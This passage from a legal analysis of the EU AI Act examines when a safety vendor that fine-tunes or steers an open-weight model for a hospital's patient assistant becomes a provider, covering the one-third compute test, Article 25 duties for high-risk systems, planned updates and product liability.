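Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a broad range of examples, including offering a download, selling access over a network and copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights, which would cover a hospital assistant that never leaves the hospital's servers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies that models they keep in-house may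 fall under the Act.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The hospital group's model easily qualifies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it developed and tested the model, for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models);
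- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to meet the two documentation duties or appoint a representative. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, must not charge for the model, and must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence limited to research, or one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. If the original developer of the hospital group's model qualifies, the group has no right under these rules to the documentation that would help it most.

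Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from any of these duties. The hospital group's original model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk.

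### Recitals 97 and 109

Article 25 of the Act makes some modifiers of high-risk AI systems into providers of those systems, but it doesn't mention modifiers of general-purpose models. The Act addresses them only in two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Recital 97 notes that developers may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models". Recital 109 says that after a modification, a provider's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example by describing the changes and the new training data in the existing documentation.

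Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose duties by themselves, so there is room for disagreement. Hacker and Holweg consider whether the Act leaves out people who modify models or makes some of them providers with limited duties. They prefer the second reading for three reasons. The original developer often doesn't know about the modification, so it makes little sense to give the duties to that developer alone. Recital 109 also refers to obligations along the value chain, which would be pointless if only one party had any. Finally, if the Act left out modifiers, someone could fine-tune a highly capable model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. These arguments are persuasive, and the Commission has adopted the same reading, so the disagreement is about which modifiers count as providers.

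### The one-third test

The European Commission considers a modifier a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission expects a change of that size to matter to authorities and to companies that build on the model. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which makes the copyright policy and the training summary relevant. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computation than training a small one. A fixed threshold would apply to people who modify large models sooner than to people who make the same changes to small ones.

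For most dense language models, meaning those that use all their weights for every token, the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out the gradients. For the hospital group's model:

| | Calculation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
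| One third of the original | 6.3 × 10²⁴ / 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The vendor's modification | 6 × 70 billion × 50 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The vendor would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to cross the threshold. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so only the number of tokens matters, and the vendor would have had to train on more than 5 trillion. The Commission also allows an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses an H100 chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. With those figures, the vendor's job took about 12 chip-hours, and crossing the threshold would have taken about 1.2 million.

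For a model without systemic risk, only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights counts toward the threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also count the computation it used to generate private synthetic data, including examples it discarded. This wouldn't change the hospital group's answer, because even if the vendor had used a model of the same size to write 500 million tokens of candidate replies, its total would be less than 1/20,000 of the threshold. Computation used for testing never counts, including tests that compare the original and modified models. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, which matters only to a modifier whose total is close to the threshold.

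It isn't clear whether successive modifications count together toward the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out this gap and advises modifiers to keep a running total. Even if modifications do count together, the hospital group would have to repeat the vendor's job every day for 270 years to reach the threshold.

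The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It gives no example of one that has. The documented safety modifications fall far short of it. Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on about 460,000 examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, a generous estimate, that is 4.6 billion tokens. A third of one trillion tokens would be about 70 times as many. A company that continued a model's general training on trillions of tokens, perhaps to teach it a new group of languages, could meet the criterion, but a safety vendor has little reason to train on that scale.

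### When the original compute is unknown

Developers don't always disclose how much computation they used. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of its general thresholds.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold (FLOP) | How far below it the vendor falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original compute, 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 100,000 times |
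| Only that the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 160,000 times |
| Only that the original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 1,600 times |

Under the last row, if the hospital group's developer had kept its training compute secret, the vendor's threshold would be 63 times lower than a third of the true figure. Oddly, the developer's secrecy would make the vendor more likely to count as a provider. But the substitute threshold applies only when the original compute can't be estimated, and for an open-weight model it usually can be. Anyone can count the model's 70 billion weights. If the modifier can show that the developer used at least one trillion tokens, the original compute was at least 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a third of that is already four times the substitute threshold.

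### The duties of a modifier that crosses the line

Following recital 109, the European Commission requires the new provider to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the hospital group's vendor had become a provider, it would have had to describe the unlearning and the adapter and account for the texts it used for them, but not for the original 15 trillion tokens. A vendor outside the EU would also need a representative there.

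The modifier's duties are much broader when the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties.

An April 2025 draft of the guidelines had another trigger for such duties. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute and the original developer's together crossed 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They approved because this would have stopped companies from escaping the heavier duties by dividing the training among themselves. The final test for modifiers omits this trigger. For example, if a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵, but the one-third test doesn't make the second company a provider because it used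 only a sixth of the original compute.

### How far to rely on the guidelines

The guidelines bind neither providers nor courts. The European Commission says that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that it will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. The guidelines also apply only to the AI Act, so staying below the one-third compute threshold does not protect the vendor from a claim for damages.

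The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Compute is only an indication of that, so staying below the one-third figure doesn't guarantee, even with the Commission, that a vendor won't count as a provider. The European Commission's FAQ is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A vendor that relies on the figure therefore has good support, but its status could still be disputed if a modification used little compute and transformed the model's abilities. The guidelines also refer to a change without specifying an increase, so removing a large share of a model's abilities might count.

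The guidelines appear not to have changed since 18 July 2025. The European Commission's publication page lists only the version from that date, and no revision had surfaced by early December 2026. Mayer Brown's legal update *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold, and the dates look like mistakes. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect in July 2026, but none of the amendments listed in the same update changes the test for modifiers.

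LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex. If the Commission changed the 10²⁵ threshold, the substitute threshold for models with systemic risk would change too.

### Who is the provider in each arrangement

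The amount of computation matters only when the modifier is independent of the original developer. The table assumes a modification well below one third.

| Arrangement | Provider | Do the original developer's duties reach the modified copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor works for the original developer | The original developer | Yes |
| The vendor works for the deployer on downloaded weights | No new provider | Probably not, though the duties for the original continue |
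| The vendor works for the deployer on a closed model | Probably the original developer | Probably yes |
| The vendor publishes the result under its own name | Disputed: no new provider, or the vendor | Probably not |
| The vendor only steers the running model | The original developer, for the unchanged model | Yes for the model, no for the steering software |

A vendor that modifies the model on behalf of the original developer does not become a provider, even if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The original developer must update its documentation and apply its copyright policy to the vendor's data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also include the modification in its continuing risk assessment.

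When the vendor works for the deployer, as in the hospital group's arrangement, a modification below the one-third threshold produces no new provider. Orrick infers from the Commission's silence that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, even for changes it didn't make. That is hard to accept for an open-weight model, because the Commission describes the lifecycle as covering work by or for the provider and notes that different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model. Orrick also points out that the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so the provider may not know about the change it would have to document. More likely, nobody has to document the vendor's change under the rules for models, which leaves a gap in the Act's transparency.

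For models with systemic risk, the original developer's duties extend somewhat further. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will alter systemic risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller modifications that it can foresee, such as someone cheaply removing the model's refusals.

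If the vendor's work did exceed the one-third threshold, the new provider would be either the vendor or the hospital group. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that has a model developed for it and then places that model on the market is the provider. This suggests that the hospital group would be the provider of a custom model that it commissions and uses to serve patients. But if the vendor made one modified model and sold copies to ten hospitals under its own brand, the vendor would be the provider. In either case, the original developer would keep its duties for the original model.

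Under another rule, the hospital group can become a provider even if nobody modifies the model. If the original developer first releases its model outside the EU and clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU, a company that still builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The limits in recital 109 would be little help, because the group would be responsible for a model whose training it knows nothing about. The group should check the licence for such an exclusion before it hires a vendor.

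The Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or a downstream company modified a model. It says control over the weights may be important, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model over a network connection. In the closed variant, the original developer controls the weights and probably runs the training on its own machines. The Commission could well treat the developer as the modifier, even though the hospital group chose the vendor and the vendor supplied the data. The change would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer would need details of the vendor's data to keep its documentation and training summary up to date.

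Lawyers disagree most about whether a vendor becomes the provider by publishing the modified model under its own name. Article 25 makes a company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system the provider of that system, and Hacker and Holweg would extend this to models by analogy. In their example, a "Prompt Company" that offers its employees an assistant called "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the provider of the model inside it. They reason that a company that lends a model its reputation should accept the duties that come with doing so. Orrick, relying on the EU's general guide to product rules, also recognises an exception for models marketed under the modifier's name.

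The Commission's guidelines contain no such exception, and the words "only if" in its test seem to exclude one. Article 3(3) also requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and 12 chip-hours of fine-tuning is hard to describe as developing a model. The branding theory is also impractical, because a company that renamed a model without changing it would have no modification to document and no means of documenting the rest. The Commission's position is stronger for small modifications, but no court has ruled on the point.

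Microsoft's handling of MAI-DS-R1 fits either view. Its data summary covers only the examples it added, which is what recital 109 would require if modifying the model had made Microsoft a provider. But the summary doesn't show that Microsoft believed it had become one.

The hospital group can easily avoid the dispute by using the model's original name in its documents, stating that the vendor modified it, and not calling the assistant anything like "HospitalGPT". An invented name such as "UnicornGPT", which Hacker and Holweg suggest would be enough, still carries some risk because it can itself be a trademark, and Article 3(3) covers trademarks.

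Steering a running model doesn't update any weights, so it uses no training compute. It's also unclear whether steering modifies the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Under those definitions, steering software that runs alongside the weights is part of the system. An adapter is harder to classify, because it is a separate file but consists of trained parameters that the model computes with.

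Sun and colleagues show why the boundary between AI models and AI systems is so unclear. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. The distinction has already affected a criminal case. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese app, of producing obscene material after finding that components of the app, rather than the underlying model, had elicited it.

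Whether steering counts as changing the model makes little difference under the one-third test. A vendor that permanently builds the steering direction into the weight matrices has changed the model on any definition, but it has still used almost no training compute. The steered model and the edited model could behave identically, and neither would make the vendor a provider under this test. The distinction matters more under the separate rules on high-risk systems, where a modifier can become the provider of a system.

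### Computation or consequences

The case for the Commission's test is mainly practical. A vendor can calculate the result before it starts work, and an authority can check it afterwards. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* similarly described the 10²³ criterion as straightforward and fairly easy for companies to assess. A high threshold also spares small companies, such as a start-up that fine-tunes a model for one hospital and cannot run a compliance department. The Commission wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden.

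The test measures computation, which is a poor indicator of risk, as the experiments with insecure code showed. It also doesn't cover changes made without training. Hacker and Holweg mention retrieval, filters and system prompts, and steering is another example. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It is looking for other criteria and may eventually use benchmarks to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

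Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise, but concluded that many smaller companies couldn't cope with the testing. They propose "compute and consequence scanning", in which the modifier first applies the one-third test and then works through a structured list of what could go wrong because of the change. Either step can make the modifier a provider, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. If the risk is one such as discrimination or false accusations, the ordinary duties follow. The heavier duties apply only if the change affects systemic risk.

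Their examples illustrate the second step. A system raises serious concern if it retrieves documents from a nuclear oversight agency, but not if it retrieves them from an ordinary company archive. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data is usually harmless, but fine-tuning on news reports that name people accused of crimes isn't, because the model may start to accuse others. In the hospital example, the scan would check whether the unlearning had damaged infection-control advice and whether the adapter made the model soothe patients without asking if they are in danger. If tests then showed that harmful answers had risen from 12 to 31 in 4,000, as in the earlier calculation, the vendor would probably be a provider on this view.

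Hacker and Holweg's proposal tracks risk much better than computation alone does, but it provides a good deal less certainty. One substantially increased risk is enough to make a modification substantial, yet they would also call a modification insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided the reduced risks matter most for the model's purpose. Both rules could easily apply to a safety vendor's modification, with opposite results. The scan also gives vendors a reason to search less thoroughly, since a more thorough search is more likely to find a problem that makes them providers.

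The importance of provider status depends on whether the model poses systemic risk. For a model that doesn't, provider status would mean documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, none of which would stop the assistant from giving a nurse wrong advice. Hacker and Holweg accept a version of this point. They would generally rely on tort law and the rules for high-risk systems when a maintenance assistant retrieves outdated instructions and a worker is hurt, and reserve model-provider status for potential catastrophes.

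The argument for a consequence test is much stronger for models with systemic risk, because the one-third test can leave nobody with a clear duty to evaluate a modified copy that has become far more dangerous. Limiting the consequence test to those models would close the worst gap without burdening the hospital group's vendor.

Hacker and Holweg advise organisations to assume, as a precaution, that significant fine-tuning makes them providers. For the hospital group, this takes little extra work. It already needs a written description of the change, and adding the sources of the training data and the vendor's copyright policy would produce most of what recital 109 calls for. The group would then be prepared if a court rejected the Commission's position.

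### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the original developer of an older model may not have its documents ready yet.

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which gives small vendors a good reason to care whether they count as providers. For a vendor with a turnover of €20 million, that maximum would be three-quarters of a year's revenue, though the actual fine could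 be far lower.

If a recall required the developer of a closed model to withdraw it, the hospital group's assistant would stop working. If the model were open-weight, withdrawing it from public download wouldn't remove the copy on the group's servers, and the guidelines don't specify whether the group could keep using it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

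Others can prompt an investigation. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of substantive enforcement"), describes three new channels: a complaint tool open to anyone, a confidential tool for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on a model and believe its provider has breached its duties. The hospital group could use the third if the original developer failed to supply documentation it owed the group.

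*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If those rules take effect, a vendor with any doubt about whether it is a provider should keep its compute estimate, training records and description of the change for the full ten years.

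## Who answers for a high-risk system built on the modified model

The hospital group will probably answer to regulators for the assistant, even if nobody becomes the provider of the modified model inside it, because the EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The group puts the assistant into service by running it for its own patients, so it is both provider and deployer. If the assistant is high-risk, the group's duties will be much heavier than the vendor's. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, those duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on why the assistant is high-risk.

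### When the assistant is high-risk

The high-risk rules apply to the hospital's system as a whole, which includes the model, the system prompt, the filters, the chat window, the link to patient records and the rule for alerting a nurse. They therefore also cover steering, which the one-third test for models largely misses.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers products, such as medical devices, and safety components of products, if they fall under certain EU safety laws and need assessment by an outside body. The other covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

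Both routes depend on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An assistant that only explains visiting hours is unlikely to be high-risk. The hospital group wants its assistant to recognise suicidal patients and alert a nurse, which probably makes it a medical device. EU law requires outside approval for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. An exception for devices that a hospital makes for its own use might take the assistant out of this route, so the group should check whether it applies.

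A disclaimer is unlikely to keep a system from being classified as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may still change them.

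The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, arrange human oversight and make it accurate and robust. Before anyone uses the system, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. The data used to train the system, including the vendor's examples of good replies to suicidal patients, must also meet quality criteria, so the group can't complete its assessment without information that only the vendor has.

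### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25 of the Act covers systems that someone else has already put on the market or into service. If the hospital group had bought a finished assistant from a medical software company, the group or its safety vendor could replace that company as the provider in three ways.

A company can become responsible for a high-risk system most simply by putting its own name or trademark on it. The Act states this explicitly for systems, but not for models. According to the European Commission's draft, the companies can allocate the duties differently by contract in this case.

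A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, illustrates the second case with a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't altered the chat system technically.

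Responsibility is harder to assign when the purpose changes gradually. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees, and some recruiters begin using it to compare candidates. Nurses might similarly start asking an office assistant which patient to see first. If such occasional use counted as changing the purpose, many ordinary customers would become providers of high-risk systems.

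A safety vendor is normally a supplier to the provider. It becomes the provider itself if it sells a finished high-risk assistant under its own name, or substantially modifies an existing one and sells the result. It can also become the provider by changing an assistant's purpose. Training a hospital information assistant to reply kindly to distressed patients does not change its purpose, but offering the same assistant as a tool that scores each patient's suicide risk would give it a medical purpose.

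The Act is less clear when a hospital hires a vendor to edit an assistant already in use. Article 25 applies to deployers and other third parties that make a substantial modification, which could mean the hospital or the vendor. The hospital seems more likely to count as the provider, because it ordered the change and decides whether patients use the result. The Act also treats an organisation that has a system developed for it as the provider. A vendor that updates the running assistant directly, without the hospital's approval, would have a weaker argument that the hospital is the provider.

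### What the first provider owes the new one

Once a new provider takes over, the software company is no longer the provider of that specific system, although it remains the provider of the copies it sold to other hospitals. It must still help the new provider comply. Before the Omnibus became law, Schnurr complained that the Act did not define the scope of this help. The European Union has since specified that it includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing and validation.

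The software company owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. It may also not know that its help is needed because, as Schnurr points out, the Act doesn't appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

This duty applies to the first provider of a system. The original developer in the hospital example published only a model's weights, so the group can't use this rule to demand the developer's help and has to rely on the rule for suppliers.

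### The supplier's written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes used in the system. The Omnibus added AI models to that list. The vendor is a supplier whichever method it uses, because its unlearning is a service, its adapter is a component, and steering software would be a tool. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

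The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools and components doesn't cover suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, this means the hospital group needs a written agreement with a developer that may not know the group exists. The model's licence is a kind of agreement, but the MIT and Apache licences don't oblige the developer to provide information or assistance. The group can collect whatever the developer has published and ask for the rest, but it has no obvious way to make the developer sign an agreement.

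The developer of a closed model might forbid high-risk uses in its terms. If it supplies a complete system, this ban removes its duty to help as the first provider, but Article 25(4), which covers suppliers, has no matching exception. Schnurr thought it unclear whether such a developer would still have to help as a supplier, and the Omnibus didn't resolve this. In practice, a developer that has forbidden medical use would probably refuse to sign an agreement to help, and the group would have to find another model.

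The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching Article 25(2) and (4). The maximum is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, except that smaller companies face the lower of the two figures. For a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum would be €600,000. But an authority may be unable to fine the vendor at all, because the new provision covers "providers and operators" and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include a mere supplier. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also distinguishes operators from their "input suppliers". The hospital group, as the provider, clearly could be fined for a missing agreement.

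### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change of any size to a system already in use is substantial if it wasn't foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered. Schnurr lists unlearning, fine-tuning, and changes to filters or human oversight among the changes that may alter a system's risks enough to affect compliance.

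Schnurr also describes the definition as direction-neutral, which suggests that an edit can be substantial even if it makes the system safer. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, suggests the opposite, because its test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The Act's definition draws on the same tradition, so a vendor whose edit only reduced risk could argue that the edit wasn't substantial, but couldn't safely rely on that argument.

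A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The *Blue Guide* lets the provider reuse earlier tests and documents for anything the change didn't affect. Fine-tuning can alter behaviour unrelated to its target, so a change to the weights may leave less to reuse. The group could reuse its tests of the login system, but not its tests of the infection-control advice.

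### Planning for the vendor's changes

The provider can avoid a new assessment by including the vendor's later changes in the first one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. An occasional edit by a vendor isn't quite the same as continued learning, but under Article 3(23), a change foreseen or planned in the first assessment isn't substantial either.

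Schnurr stresses that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A plan that allowed the vendor to "improve safety as needed" would set no limits that anyone could check. The hospital group's plan might instead specify:

- that the vendor may retrain the suicide-response adapter up to four times a year, on the same kinds of data, and may change nothing else;
- that the assistant must miss fewer than 1% of veiled mentions of suicide;
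- that its accuracy on infection control may not fall more than two percentage points below that of the assessed version;
- that the group must test each update on 4,000 fresh messages before any patient uses it;
- that the group will keep or restore the last approved version if an update fails.

The group could accept an update with up to 29 misses in 4,000 independent messages and be reasonably confident that the true miss rate was below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, that many messages would produce 40 misses on average, and 29 or fewer only about 4% of the time. An update with 38 misses would also score under 1%, but it could easily score that low by chance even if its true rate were 1%.

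The group should compare each update with the version it assessed, not with the previous update. If each update could be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, ten updates could make the system two points worse without any of them breaking the rule. The plan should also cover switching the adapter off, which would give patients a system that nobody had assessed, even though it might seem like a harmless return to the original model.

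Schnurr notes that the provider can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more effort at the start but saves effort later, so it is probably worthwhile for the hospital group, which expects repeated work from the vendor.

### Three versions of the hospital case

The result depends on when the vendor makes the change and on who built the assistant.

| When the vendor makes the change | The group built the assistant | The group bought it from a software company |
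| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the conformity assessment | The group is the provider; the vendor is a supplier | The company is the provider; the vendor supplies the company |
| After it, unforeseen and substantial | The group remains the provider and needs a new assessment | The group probably becomes the provider and needs a new assessment; the company must help unless it ruled out such changes |
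| After it, foreseen and within the limits | The group remains the provider; no new assessment | The company remains the provider; no new assessment |

If the vendor finishes before the assessment, the group assesses the vendor's work as part of the system. Suppose the unlearning damaged the advice on isolating infectious patients. The group should have found this in its tests, and a regulator would ask the group why it didn't. The group can seek redress from the vendor under their agreement, but its own duties to the regulator stay the same.

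In the second version, the assistant has been running on the unmodified model for a year when it misses a suicidal message, and the group hires the vendor in a hurry. The unlearning and the adapter both affect the assistant's accuracy, and nobody planned for either. The group must complete a new assessment before patients can use the modified model. Until then, it must keep running the unmodified one or switch the assistant off. The same rule applies when hospital staff fine-tune the model on discharge letters. If that brings back the hazardous biology knowledge, the group is responsible for an unassessed change, even though the vendor's work was sound when delivered.

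In the third version, the vendor retrains the adapter under the plan, the update passes, and the group can use it straight away. But if the group bought the assistant, the software company has to foresee the edit in its own assessment. The group can't add a plan afterwards, so before buying, it should ask whether the assessment covers such edits.

### Retraining, replacement models and chained systems

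Some changes are difficult to classify even with a plan. Schnurr describes an employer that regularly retrains its recruitment system on the last twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system's accuracy for different demographic groups may shift. He argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial, and suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial change. That seems sensible, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported CERRE's series, would all benefit from a light rule on updates.

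In another of his cases, the seller of the recruitment system replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which significantly changes its accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification again depends on what the first assessment allowed for. For the hospital, a new model would mean repeating the unlearning and training a new adapter. A plan can set the tests in advance, but nobody can know how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform. The group should therefore expect a new assessment unless whoever assessed the assistant has clearly accepted replacement models as part of the plan. In the closed variant, the developer could replace the model overnight, and the group would have to judge a change it hadn't chosen.

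In Schnurr's most troubling case, a hospital uses four linked systems from different companies. System A estimates each patient's risk from surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it warns staff that a patient is getting worse. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds. The company behind A then releases a planned update that makes A's estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

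Suppose C watches patients more closely when A estimates their risk at above 10%. If the update lowers a patient's estimate from 12% to 8%, C watches that patient less closely and the warning comes later. C has become less safe even though A has improved, nobody has changed C, and no single company has made a substantial modification.

The vendor's work could have the same effect. If the new adapter makes the assistant flag twice as many messages, a paging system tuned to the old number might delay some of the alerts. The Act doesn't make clear who is responsible for the combination. Schnurr points to the suppliers' agreements and to the provider's duty to monitor a system in use. Arthur Cox, a law firm, says the Commission's draft treats linked systems as high-risk when their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, but this classification doesn't settle how responsibility is divided.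 The hospital is probably the only party that can see the whole chain, so it should test it from end to end after every update, including planned ones.

### Dates and missing guidance

The Council of the EU gave the Digital Omnibus its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. If the hospital's assistant qualifies as high-risk by both routes, the group should prepare for the earlier date. Article 25 follows the same timetable, so the Act doesn't yet require the written agreement with the vendor.

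The Commission may loosen the Act's rules for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because other product laws give equivalent protection, and Article 25 is one of the provisions it may limit.

A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification. Having a safety vendor modify an older assistant after the deadline could therefore bring it under all the high-risk rules, even though leaving its faults unfixed would not. The group also couldn't easily argue that it had planned the change, because an older assistant may never have been assessed under the Act. The group would be better off having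 the vendor finish before the deadline.

The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification, which could settle whether a hired vendor or its customer counts as the modifier. Neither had appeared by early December 2026. In late November, Uuk reported on a different document, a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must carry out. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

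## Who pays for harm under EU product liability law

The AI Act by itself gives an injured patient no compensation. Her best claim in the EU will usually rest on *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for certain injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. The hospital group is the easiest party for her to claim against, because it had the assistant built and put it into use. Whether she can also claim against the vendor or the original developer depends largely on whether the developer controlled the change to its model.

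### What the Directive covers

Under the Directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or reaches it over a network. Services as such are not products, and neither is information, such as the text of an e-book or "mere source code". The assistant is software that does harm by running, and the Directive also covers intangible components, so two arguments a defendant might make look weak: that a file of weights is only data, since it does nothing until other software runs it, and that a bad reply is only information, like a mistake in a medical textbook. But the Directive's recitals mention AI systems and not AI models, so a developer that supplied only weights has some basis for arguing that they are not a product.

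A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. If its purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. This is a demanding standard for an assistant that is supposed to notice suicidal patients. An on-screen warning wouldn't help the group much, because warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

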